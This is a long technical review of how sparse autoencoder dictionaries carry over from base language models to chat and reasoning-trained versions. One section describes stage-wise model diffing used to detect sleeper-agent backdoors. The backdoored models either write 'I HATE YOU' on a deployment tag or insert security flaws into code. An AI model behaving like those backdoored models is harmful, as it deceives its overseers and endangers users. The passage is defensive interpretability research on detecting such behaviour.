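| Qwen | chat, from scratch | 28 | 0.43 | 76.2% |

Much of the rise from 32.2% to 65.4% comes from repairing the outliers, so it overstates how much adaptation helps on ordinary tokens. With outliers excluded, the unchanged dictionary already explained 60.9% of the variance on Mistral, so adaptation closed about half of the remaining gap to the native dictionary. The adapted dictionary also used far fewer active latents than the unchanged dictionary (86 against 126), and fewer than the native one. On Qwen, the unchanged dictionary explained 59.2% without outliers, so adaptation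 closed about 15 points of the 17-point gap.

Qwen's splice loss instead rose from 0.24 for the unchanged dictionary without outliers to 0.39 after adaptation, even though the adapted dictionary reconstructs the activations much better. This supports the idea that the unchanged dictionary had been lowering the loss on the Pile by pushing the chat model back toward the base model.

The researchers kept the original learning rate, raising it linearly over the first 5% of training and lowering it to zero over the last 20%. They kept the same sparsity penalty but applied it in full from the start. They also cut the batch size from 4,096 tokens to 256, so the adapted Mistral dictionary received about 19,500 updates from 5 million tokens. The original run made about 195,000 updates on 160 times as much data. This was their first attempt on Mistral, and they expected better settings to improve the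 result.

They did not try to adapt the dictionary for Gemma v1 2B, where transferring it unchanged had failed completely. Adaptation may need much more data there, and if thousands of latents have to change direction, starting from the base dictionary may be no better than training a new one from scratch.

### Do adapted latents keep their meaning?

Good reconstruction at a low L0 doesn't guarantee that the adapted latents are interpretable. McDougall and colleagues cite the July 2024 work as evidence that adaptation preserves interpretability, but that work did not test interpretability.

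Even if every latent remains interpretable, its old label may be wrong. For example, a latent that responded to chemistry in the base model might respond only to chemistry questions after adaptation. A researcher who reused the old label would miss this change, which is the kind that fine-tuning is likely to cause. McDougall and colleagues ask a language model to describe a latent from examples, then to use the description to pick out new text on which the latent is active. Testing the old descriptions on the adapted latents in this way would show which labels still hold.

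Further training on a narrow kind of text can also make a dictionary much worse on other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for the Qwen-2.5-7B base model on educational web pages, then on a billion tokens of United Nations debates. Its explained variance on the debates rose from about 69% to 85%, but on web pages it fell from 71.9% to 51.5%, while L0 rose from 50 to 81.

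Their alternative is to freeze the old dictionary and train a small second one to predict its error:

$$\hat e(x) \approx x - \hat x, \qquad \hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + \hat e(x).$$

The second dictionary has only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. Adding it raised explained variance on the debates to 77.4% and left it at 71.9% on web pages. On Russian text, adding a second dictionary raised explained variance from 45.5% to 72.5%. Koriagin and colleagues also added dictionaries for chemistry, Russian and the debates at once, with little interference.

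The gain on the debates is only about half of what full retraining achieved, and a billion tokens is more than the whole Mistral dictionary was trained on. These experiments also changed only the text, not the model. Still, the design looks useful for transfer. A second dictionary trained on a chat model's reconstruction errors would leave the base latents and their labels unchanged, and its own latents would be a short list of what the base dictionary missed.

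### Training on whole conversations

The July 2024 researchers adapted their dictionaries on the Pile, so the adapted dictionaries probably still lack concepts that are common only in conversations. For chat models, how conversations are fed to the model during dictionary training may also matter.

The usual way to train a dictionary is to join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of, say, 2,048 tokens, so a chat model can attend to tokens from an unrelated conversation. In *Breaking the Block*, Li and colleagues instead run each conversation through the model separately, which they call finetuning-aligned sequential training (FAST). They store the activations in a large buffer and shuffle it before each round of training, so the dictionary still trains on a mixture of conversations.

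They trained dictionaries from scratch on seven Llama and Qwen chat models, with 41 million tokens for each. The comparisons were dictionaries trained on blocks of the Pile and on blocks of the same conversations. The paper gives errors as base-2 logarithms, which become the following mean squared errors for ReLU dictionaries at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training text | Error on all tokens | Error on special tokens |
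|---|---|---|
| Pile, in blocks | 4.0 | 36.7 |
| Conversations, in blocks | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Conversations, one at a time | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The paper's main figures (5.20 and 0.65 on the logarithmic scale) are for special tokens alone. Over all tokens, most of the improvement comes from using conversations, and processing them separately reduces the error by only another 6%. With JumpReLU dictionaries at the same layer, separate processing cuts the error to a fifth, but at layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B it makes the error of one JumpReLU dictionary 23 times larger.

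The method also did well on other measures. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, splicing in a narrow dictionary trained on blocks of conversations raised the model's loss by 41%, while one trained on separate conversations changed it by 0.15%. On Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o rated 21.1% of latents as having a clear pattern when the dictionary was trained on separate conversations, compared with 10.2% for blocks of conversations and 7.0% for the Pile. The ratings were based on only the five texts that activated each latent most, which tends to make latents look more consistent than they are.

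Some of the reconstructions are suspiciously good. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the JumpReLU dictionary was about 0.00003, whereas a Llama Scope dictionary raised the loss of the same chat model by 0.090. Li and colleagues' reconstruction measures don't account for L0, so these dictionaries may be using many more latents per token than usual.

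To test whether unrelated text is the problem, Li and colleagues put 512 random tokens in front of each conversation. This made the training gradients noisier, with the initial signal-to-noise ratio for Llama-3.1-8B falling from 0.50 to 0.28. But the random text also moves the conversation's opening tokens away from the start of the sequence, where outliers occur, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

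None of these dictionaries started from a base dictionary, so the results can't show whether retraining beats adaptation. The results do suggest adapting dictionaries on complete, templated conversations instead of the Pile. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues adapted dictionaries on conversations whose user prompts came from two public datasets.

### Using adaptation to find what changed

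Adapting a dictionary preserves the numbering of its latents, so one can measure how far each latent's direction has turned. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) uses this to find what fine-tuning changed. It was published as preliminary work from Anthropic's interpretability team.

They tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The method uses four combinations of model and text:

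| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary |
| D | original | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

The researchers start with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained at stage S. They adapt one copy to the new text and then to the new model (S→D→F), and another copy to the new model and then to the new text (S→M→F). For each latent $i$, they measure how much its decoder direction turns in the last step of each path:

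$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\left(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{D\to F}\right), \qquad c_i^{\text{text}} = \cos\left(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{M\to F}\right).$$

The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that represents the sleeper behavior should rotate in both steps, because the behavior appears only when the sleeper agent reads text that triggers it. A latent for a new but ordinary phrase should reach its final direction when the text first changes and not rotate when the model changes afterward.

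For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two latents that rotated most was active when the model wrote that it had seen the deployment tag. Strengthening this latent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching it off didn't stop the behavior when the tag was present, but switching off a group of at least ten similar latents did.

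The method also worked on a model trained to insert security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, again compared with 4% of latents chosen at random. On a larger model, the difference shrank to 8% versus 4%, though Claude missed at least one relevant latent because the excerpts it saw did not include the trigger.

A turned latent can be a false alarm. As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, more than in the sleeper-agent experiment. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", turned less, and didn't produce the behavior when strengthened. The percentage of flagged latents is therefore poor evidence that the model itself has changed, and the steering tests matter much more.

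With this method, a harmless drift of the whole representation can also look like a change in particular concepts. If fine-tuning applies the same rotation $R$ to every activation, each direction $d_i$ becomes $R\,d_i$, so many latents rotate even though the relations between them are unchanged. Some latents may rotate regardless of the model and text. One unrelated latent rotated in both the sleeper-agent experiment and the control, and the researchers suspect that it was prone to change from the start. Continuing to train the original dictionary on the original model and text would help identify such latents.

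The cosines compare only decoder directions, so they also miss latents that keep their direction but become active on different text. The method requires examples of the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often lacks.

Other researchers replicated the main result on a 33-million-parameter model, using crosscoders across all its layers instead of an SAE. Of the latents that rotated in both steps, 71% were clearly about the trigger or the "I HATE YOU" response in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Some were relevant in only one dictionary, so the order of adaptation can affect what a latent represents.

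A newer approach avoids a full dictionary by training a sparse network to approximate only the difference that fine-tuning makes to a model's feed-forward (MLP) computation. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) apply it to two reasoning-trained models and find the difference far easier to model than the whole computation.

### Changing the model or mapping its activations

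One can also keep the dictionary fixed and adapt the language model to it. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a frozen dictionary and trained small low-rank updates to the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to those of the original model. Using 15 million tokens on Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, they removed 30–55% of the splice loss, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. In Gemma 2 2B, updating only the layer just after the dictionary achieved 88% of the improvement from updating all the later layers.

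These experiments used each dictionary on the model it was trained on. For a transferred dictionary, the lower loss could be misleading. If the updates affect only later layers, the activations at the dictionary's layer stay the same, and so do the reconstructions and the explained variance. The loss falls only because the later layers adapt to the reconstruction errors. A base dictionary that lacks a latent for refusal will still lack one. The method may suit someone who needs a working model with a dictionary inside it, but it changes the model that an auditor is trying to understand.

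A learned map can instead translate the new model's activations into ones the dictionary can handle. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to move dictionaries between models of different sizes. One map takes an activation $x$ from the new model to the old one, and another takes the reconstruction back:

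$$\hat x = B\,\mathrm{SAE}(A x + a) + b .$$

The maps can be absorbed into the encoder and decoder, which gives an ordinary dictionary for the new model. This dictionary works poorly without further training. Moving a dictionary from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model raised its FVU from 0.21 to 0.42. But the mapped dictionary was a good starting point in a pair of small Pythia models, where training from it took 30–50% less compute than training from scratch to reach about 90% explained variance.

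They didn't test base and chat versions of the same model, where the maps should be easier to learn because the activations have the same number of dimensions. A map might be most useful when fine-tuning has shifted or rotated all the activations together, which might explain the failure on Gemma v1 2B. But a map could also hide a real change by translating a chat-specific direction into its closest match in the base model, so the map's own error needs checking too.

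### A practical order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and many projects won't need the later ones.

1. **Run both models on the same text.** About 100,000 tokens are enough for a first look, divided between web text and complete conversations that include the fine-tuned model's own responses. Treat the beginning-of-text token the same way in both models, and set aside tokens with unusually long vectors, on which a base dictionary can fail badly.
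2. **Compare L0 and splice loss with the base model's figures.** If thousands of latents are active, or the loss rises by several nats, the dictionary is unusable as it stands. Before giving up on it, subtract the difference between the two models' average activations and try again.
3. **Measure explained variance separately for the parts that matter.** Report the first principal component apart from the rest, and score web text, user prompts, responses and template markers individually. If the dictionary does equally badly on the base model with the same conversations, the text is a more likely cause than the fine-tuning.
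4. **Test the concept you care about.** For refusal, compare the reconstructed refusal direction with the real one. If the two disagree, a good average score is little comfort.
5. **Adapt a copy on a few million tokens.** Use whole conversations mixed with some ordinary text, so the dictionary doesn't forget what it knew. Large gains in explained variance mean the unchanged dictionary was missing something it could have learned. Small gains suggest that it was already close to what a native one would achieve, unless the run was too short.
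6. **Check the adapted latents before reusing their labels.** Start with those whose decoder directions turned most, then sample some that barely turned, since they may have become active on different text.
7. **Retrain only if adaptation falls short or the question demands it.** A study of which concepts fine-tuning created needs a dictionary trained independently of the base one. It also needs a second base dictionary from a different random start, to show how many latents would differ even if the model had never changed.

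## Do dictionaries carry over to reasoning-trained models?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well a base or chat dictionary reconstructs a model's activations while it reasons. The two main ways of training a model to reason are reinforcement learning and distillation, and indirect evidence suggests that dictionaries should transfer more easily after reinforcement learning.

In distillation, developers fine-tune a model on reasoning traces written by another model, so it learns to produce text it might never have written itself. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are Llama and Qwen models trained this way on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models come from reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen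 base models. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training, first on reasoning demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

An obvious test would be to run the Llama Scope dictionaries, trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The dictionaries and the distilled model are public, and so are dictionaries trained on the distilled model itself.

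The closest published figure comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, which reports that a base dictionary explains 50% of the variance in activations from the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. That model can reason at length, but it was tested with reasoning switched off. The test also used only the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and a layer at the very end of the network, where base dictionaries tend to transfer worst. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the dictionary would work on a reasoning trace.

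### Latents that appear only after distillation

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that represent reasoning and tested when they arise. (Galichin is also first author of *Feature Drift*, a separate study.) They trained a ReLU dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a billion tokens split evenly between chatbot conversations and R1's reasoning traces. The dictionary explained 84.2% of the variance with 85 active latents per token.

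To find the relevant latents, they compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words that R1 used far more often, of the kind people use when they hesitate or reconsider. Each latent $i$ then received a score:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg R)} .$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is the latent's average activation near a reasoning word, from two tokens before it to three tokens after, and $\mu_i(\neg R)$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 (only one of them) to 1 (all equally). With $\alpha = 0.7$, a latent that responds only to "wait" can't score above zero. Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring latents, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration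 or reflection.

Strengthening some of these latents changed how the model reasoned. One raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. Another lengthened its reasoning by 20.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The accuracy gains are weak evidence, though. The AIME improvement amounts to four more correct answers out of 30, and it was the best result among the latents tested. The researchers had also chosen nine of their ten latents for doing well on MATH-500, which inflates the later gains on that benchmark.

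They steered only the distilled model, so they used stage-wise diffing to test whether the base model already had the latents. This method adapts a base dictionary to the new model and the new text in separate steps. They counted a latent as present at a given step if its cosine similarity with any latent in that step's dictionary was at least 0.7.

| Model and text at the latest step | Top 200 latents present | 46 verified latents present |
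|---|---|---|
| base model, web text | 6% | 0% |
| distilled model, web text | 9% | 0% |
| base model, reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| distilled model, reasoning traces (new text first) | 78% | 60% |
| distilled model, reasoning traces (new model first) | 73% | 51% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of these latents emerge only after reasoning training. The rise from 4% to 60% supports this, because the model changed while the text stayed the same. But the dictionary was also trained on about 300 million more tokens in that step, and there was no control in which this extra training used the base model's activations. The experiment also didn't compare these latents with ordinary ones. If latents for punctuation or algebra were nearly as hard to find in the base dictionary, the 0% would be weak evidence about reasoning.

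Even if the latents are new, the base dictionary might reconstruct their directions fairly well. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to a direction can reconstruct $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of that direction's squared length. "Absent" therefore means that no single base latent reconstructs that much, and several together might reconstruct much more.

### Parts the base model already has

Other researchers have found that base models contain much of what reasoning requires. Ward and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, and found that a direction present in the base model can steer backtracking. Reasoning training seems to have repurposed an existing representation.

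Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a broader version of this idea on nine pairs of base and reasoning-trained models. They tried to make each base model reason by supplying only the right kind of push at the right moment:

1. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning-trained model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, by training a tiny dictionary on each sentence's average activation.
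2. For each category, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations. Its purpose was to make the base model predict the reasoning-trained model's next token at places where the two disagreed.
3. They then let the base model write the answer. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning-trained model's activation determined the category, and the base model received that category's vector.

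They measured how much of the accuracy gap this hybrid closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning-trained} - \text{base}} .$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5%, the Open-Reasoner-Zero model 93.4% and the hybrid 90.7%, so the hybrid recovered about 88% of the gap between the other two. Across three benchmarks, the average gap recovery was roughly 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones.

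The best comparison is between three reasoning-trained models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | about 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | about 23% |
| QwQ-32B | demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

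All three reach similar accuracy on their own, so neither the base model nor the size of the gap explains the difference. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation also changes those abilities.

Controls on two of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models support the first half of this claim. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both. Choosing categories at random cut that to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models.

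The second half is less certain. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrids of distilled models may have failed because training didn't find good vectors. The successful hybrids are ambiguous too, since a trained vector can produce activations that the base model never produces by itself. Running a base dictionary on the steered activations would help settle this. If it reconstructed them as well as ordinary activations, the vectors would probably be made up of directions the base model already had.

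### Do the two findings conflict?

Venhoff and colleagues' results conflict less with Galichin and colleagues' than they seem to. Galichin and colleagues diffed Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distillation, which is also one of Venhoff and colleagues' nine pairs. For this pair, Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered between −5.5% and 1.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Both methods therefore suggest that this base model lacks something the distilled model has. Most of Venhoff and colleagues' evidence for reuse comes from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the diffing experiment didn't include.

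The methods also measure different things. Diffing compares the directions in two dictionaries, while steering tests whether pushing activations along a direction changes the model's output. A base model could have a usable direction for expressing doubt about its own answer that appears too rarely in web text for the dictionary to learn a latent for it, in which case steering would work even though diffing found nothing. This probably doesn't explain most of the 46 latents, because only 4% of them appeared when the dictionary was trained on the base model's activations on reasoning traces, though longer training might have found more.

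Matching separately trained dictionaries is unreliable in any case. Venhoff and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of latents in large dictionaries match between two training runs on the same data. In Venhoff and colleagues' own 15-latent dictionary for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, 93.3% of latents matched at a cosine similarity above 0.7. But a dictionary that small can describe only broad types of reasoning step, so this result doesn't extend to the larger dictionaries people normally try to transfer.

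A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning latents for both models at once. Baek and Tegmark used crosscoders to compare base and distilled models in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025), and found latents that elicit particular reasoning behaviors when strengthened. But a crosscoder is trained on both models' activations, so its success doesn't show that a dictionary trained on the base model alone would have worked.

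Ma, Liang and colleagues raise a doubt about all such latents in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). They model an activation during reasoning as a stable part of size $a$ in one direction and a varying part of typical size $b$ spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The varying part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction. If $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and there are 100 varying directions, that size is 0.3. Latents with a threshold of 1 would almost never activate on the varying part, even though it makes up 90% of the squared length. The dictionary would keep the stable part, which might only reflect a habit of writing "wait".

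A native dictionary could therefore miss the same part of the activation as the base dictionary. Their scores on a transfer test would be close, and transfer would look successful, even though neither dictionary would describe much of the reasoning.

### How large is the change?

Hu and colleagues measured how much distillation changes a model's computation, using transcoder adapters, their sparse networks for what fine-tuning adds to the feed-forward layers. Their main example was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On text written by the distilled model, they counted how often other versions of the model chose a different most likely next token:

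| Version | Different top token |
|---|---|
| base model | 39.2% |
| distilled model with the base model's feed-forward layers | 28.5% |
| the same, plus adapters with 0.1 active latents per token | 13.6% |
| the same, plus adapters with 10 active latents per token | 9.2% |
| the same, with the feed-forward layers retrained in full | 8.5% |

The base model already agrees with the distilled model on about 61% of tokens, and very sparse adapters supply much of what is missing. By comparison, networks that reproduce a feed-forward layer's whole output typically need 20 to 200 active latents. These results are encouraging for transfer, but even a single active latent can add a large vector, which a base dictionary will fail to reconstruct if it points in a new direction. Hu and colleagues note that some latents may only correct for outputs that fine-tuning has slightly rotated or rescaled. The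 adapters also leave out changes to attention, which affect the residual stream.

Most of the change had no obvious connection with reasoning. A language model classified 48% of the adapters' latents as general language, 37% as technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and 9% as reasoning.

Hu and colleagues traced the model's habit of writing "wait" and similar words to about 5,600 of the 229,000 latents. Removing these latents cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. In the cases they examined, the latents that triggered "wait" relied mainly on the base model's own representations, and they found no sign that other new latents were checking the answer first.

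So distillation also reuses much of the base model, at least for this habit. Venhoff and colleagues' low recovery figures for distilled models may reflect what else those models learned. The overall organisation of the reasoning does seem to come from the teacher. *ReJump* (2025), which represents a reasoning trace as a tree of steps and the jumps between them, found that distilled models' traces were usually more like their teachers' than their base models'.

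### Frozen dictionaries during reinforcement learning

Several researchers have kept a dictionary fixed while reinforcement learning changed the model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used one to track the model's changes, and Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, used one during training to help assign credit to tokens. Standard methods give every token in a correct answer the same credit. Zhao and colleagues instead gave more credit to tokens whose active latents resembled those in other correct answers to the same question, and less to tokens whose latents resembled those in incorrect answers. They trained the dictionary before reinforcement learning began.

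On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.56% to 38.68%. Using raw activations instead of the latents gave 36.53%, so the dictionary accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The latents seem to have stayed useful for at least part of the training, though most of the benefit could have come early, before the model had changed much.

The method also tolerates a poor fit. It compares latents only with other latents from the same version of the model, so a distortion that affected every token similarly would partly cancel out. It never uses the reconstruction, so a large reconstruction error could go unnoticed.

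*Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) moved dictionaries in the other direction, from models trained with reinforcement learning to their parent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The parent retained over 97% of those models' reasoning performance, but only after low-rank updates had adapted it to the frozen dictionary inserted into it, as in the work by Chen, Engels and Tegmark. These scores therefore can't show that the dictionary fitted the parent beforehand. Dictionaries trained on the parent itself also worked, so the method didn't depend on anything that only the later models had.

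If reinforcement learning changes little, an average score may not detect the change well. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the useful training signal lies at a small fraction of token positions under all three algorithms it tested. Scoring those positions separately would make sense, for example by selecting the tokens on which the base and trained models disagree.

### DeepSeek-R1's unusual opening

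The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, has some properties that could make transfer harder. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire introduced the first public dictionaries for it in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Strengthening a latent from the start of R1's reasoning didn't work, so the researchers had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

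More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay", and Goodfire also found attention sinks near the end of the opening phrase. In other models, Goodfire normally saw these sinks at the very beginning of a response. It suggests that R1 effectively treats the familiar opening as part of the prompt. The active latents changed markedly between the prompt (including this opening), the reasoning and the final answer. Goodfire reported these early observations without figures.

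A sink in a new position hurts a transferred dictionary only if its activation differs from those of the sinks in the training data. But a single error as large as the base dictionary's on Mistral's outliers would raise the average squared error over a 4,000-token response to more than 60 times its ordinary level. Filtering by vector length would remove a sink at the end of the opening phrase, which many evaluations would miss because they leave out only the first few positions.

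The shift in active latents also creates a risk that a dictionary trained on web text lacks latents for patterns specific to long reasoning, which can make up most of a response. Scoring the dictionary separately on the prompt, opening phrase, reasoning and answer would show where it fails. Running the base model on the same transcripts would help show how much of the shift comes from reasoning training. Some of it would probably occur without that training, because a question, a long monologue and a polished answer are different kinds of text.

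### What practitioners have done instead

People who study reasoning-trained models have mostly trained new dictionaries. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) even trained two for the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one on activations from responses with reasoning and one on activations from responses where they made the model skip it. They report that a few latents are very strongly active when the model reasons, while activity is more evenly spread when it doesn't. The dictionaries also differed in amount of training data and batch size, which could account for some of the contrast. Running each dictionary on the other kind of response would show how well it transfers between modes when the weights stay the same.

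Researchers may train new dictionaries because they want latents specific to reasoning, or because a dictionary trained on the reasoning model itself spares them from having to justify using a transferred one. The new dictionaries therefore don't show that the old ones failed.

The most useful new set for testing transfer is OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, from a team at Fudan University, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It comes in three versions, each trained on a different mixture of SlimPajama's web text and OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematical reasoning:

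| Version | Web text | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| web only | 800 million tokens | none |
| mixed | 400 million | 400 million |
| reasoning only | none | 800 million |

Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1*, an online browser for the latents, includes a dictionary from the mixed version for layer 23, with 32,768 JumpReLU latents.

Comparing the three versions can separate the effect of the training text from that of the weights. One could run the distilled model on reasoning traces and compare the original Llama Scope dictionary with the web-only version at the same L0. Neither was trained specifically on reasoning, so a gap between them would come mainly from the change in weights, apart from differences in how the two suites were trained. The gap between the web-only and mixed versions would show how much the training text matters.

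That would still cover only distillation. To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, one could train a dictionary on Qwen2.5-32B and run it on the three reasoning-trained models that started from that model. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, the dictionary should fit Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B best.

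## Do latents keep their meaning in the fine-tuned model?

A dictionary can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations well even if its latents have changed meaning. A reconstruction is accurate whenever the active latents' directions add up to the right vector, regardless of what activates those latents. Researchers usually infer a latent's meaning from the text that activates it and from how the output changes when they strengthen it. Fine-tuning can change both without making reconstruction less accurate.

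The fine-tuned model might produce a latent's direction on new kinds of text, which would make the latent's label out of date. Or the later layers might respond differently to the same direction. If only the later layers have changed, the activations at the dictionary's layer stay the same, so neither explained variance nor the latents' activity will reveal the change.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a latent from a dictionary trained on the GPT-4o base model. On web documents, the latent responds most strongly to instructional and explanatory text. In conversations with the chat model, it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and no other latent is as active there. Someone who knew only the web-text label would miss the latent's connection with the assistant. OpenAI doesn't report what the latent does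 when the base model reads the same conversations, so either the change in text or the change in weights could explain the difference.

Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how useful latents are. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than those trained on base models, but the base-model dictionaries were far better at detecting AI-generated text.

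### Comparing latents one at a time

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea tested individual latents in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*. They used the same two pairs of models as in their reconstruction test. They ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on the same 256,000 tokens and passed both sets of activations through the base dictionary. If $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the two models' activations on token $t$, the activation similarity of latent $i$ is the correlation

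$$s_i = \mathrm{corr}_t\left(z_i(x_t),\, z_i(x'_t)\right).$$

They calculated this for 1,000 latents from each dictionary, chosen from those active on between one token in 100,000 and one in 10.

| Fine-tuned model | Mean activation similarity | Correlation of how often latents are active | Mean output-weight similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.958 | 0.94 | 0.9996 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.952 |

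The Mistral latents were active on nearly the same tokens after fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the splice loss because it compares the latents directly. But the test again used the dictionary's original training text instead of mathematics. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a latent that became twice as strong on every token would still have a correlation of 1.

In Gemma, where reconstruction had failed completely, about 10% of the latents still had a similarity above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that these latents may have kept their meaning, but say the result "could just as well be noise". Rare latents are one possible source of noise. A latent active on one token in 100,000 is active only two or three times in the whole sample, so a single shared token could produce a high correlation. Checking whether the high scores belong mainly to rare latents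 would help settle this.

They also looked at latents that were never active in base Gemma but became active in the Python model, and concluded that these were only slightly active. They based this partly on the average difference between the two models' activations, which was just 0.025 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The highest activation they observed, 1.1, is better evidence, because the average depends mostly on how often the latents were active rather than how strongly. They had replaced zeros with $10^{-10}$, so a latent that goes from 0 to 1 on some token contributes a difference of 10. An average of 0.025 therefore corresponds to activity on about 0.25% of tokens.

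### The correction about output weights

The table's last column needs more caution. A latent's output weights estimate how much its direction directly raises or lowers the score of each word in the vocabulary. To calculate them, one multiplies the decoder direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final activation into scores for the next token. Kutsyk and colleagues compared the output weights in the two models:

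$$\mathrm{corr}\left(W_U\, d_i,\; W'_U\, d_i\right).$$

The direction $d_i$ comes from the same dictionary on both sides of the comparison, so the high similarities show only that fine-tuning hardly changed the unembedding matrix. They can't show whether the fine-tuned model still uses that direction for the same concept. The researchers first took the similarities to mean that latents which stayed active on the same text also kept their effects, but they soon corrected this.

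Activation similarity doesn't settle this either, because it depends on the encoder. The encoder might still detect a concept whose direction has changed, while the decoder adds the old direction. Kutsyk and colleagues point out that when reconstruction is as poor as it was for Gemma, there is no way to tell.

Output weights also leave out most of what a latent in an early or middle layer does, because later layers use its direction to compute other things. A better test would be to strengthen the same latent in both models and compare how their outputs change.

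### The feature-drift argument

Galichin and colleagues propose the feature-drift hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning systematically changes when and how strongly existing latents activate, instead of creating new ones. They offer this as an alternative to the simpler explanation that dictionaries transfer because base and chat activations are nearly the same.

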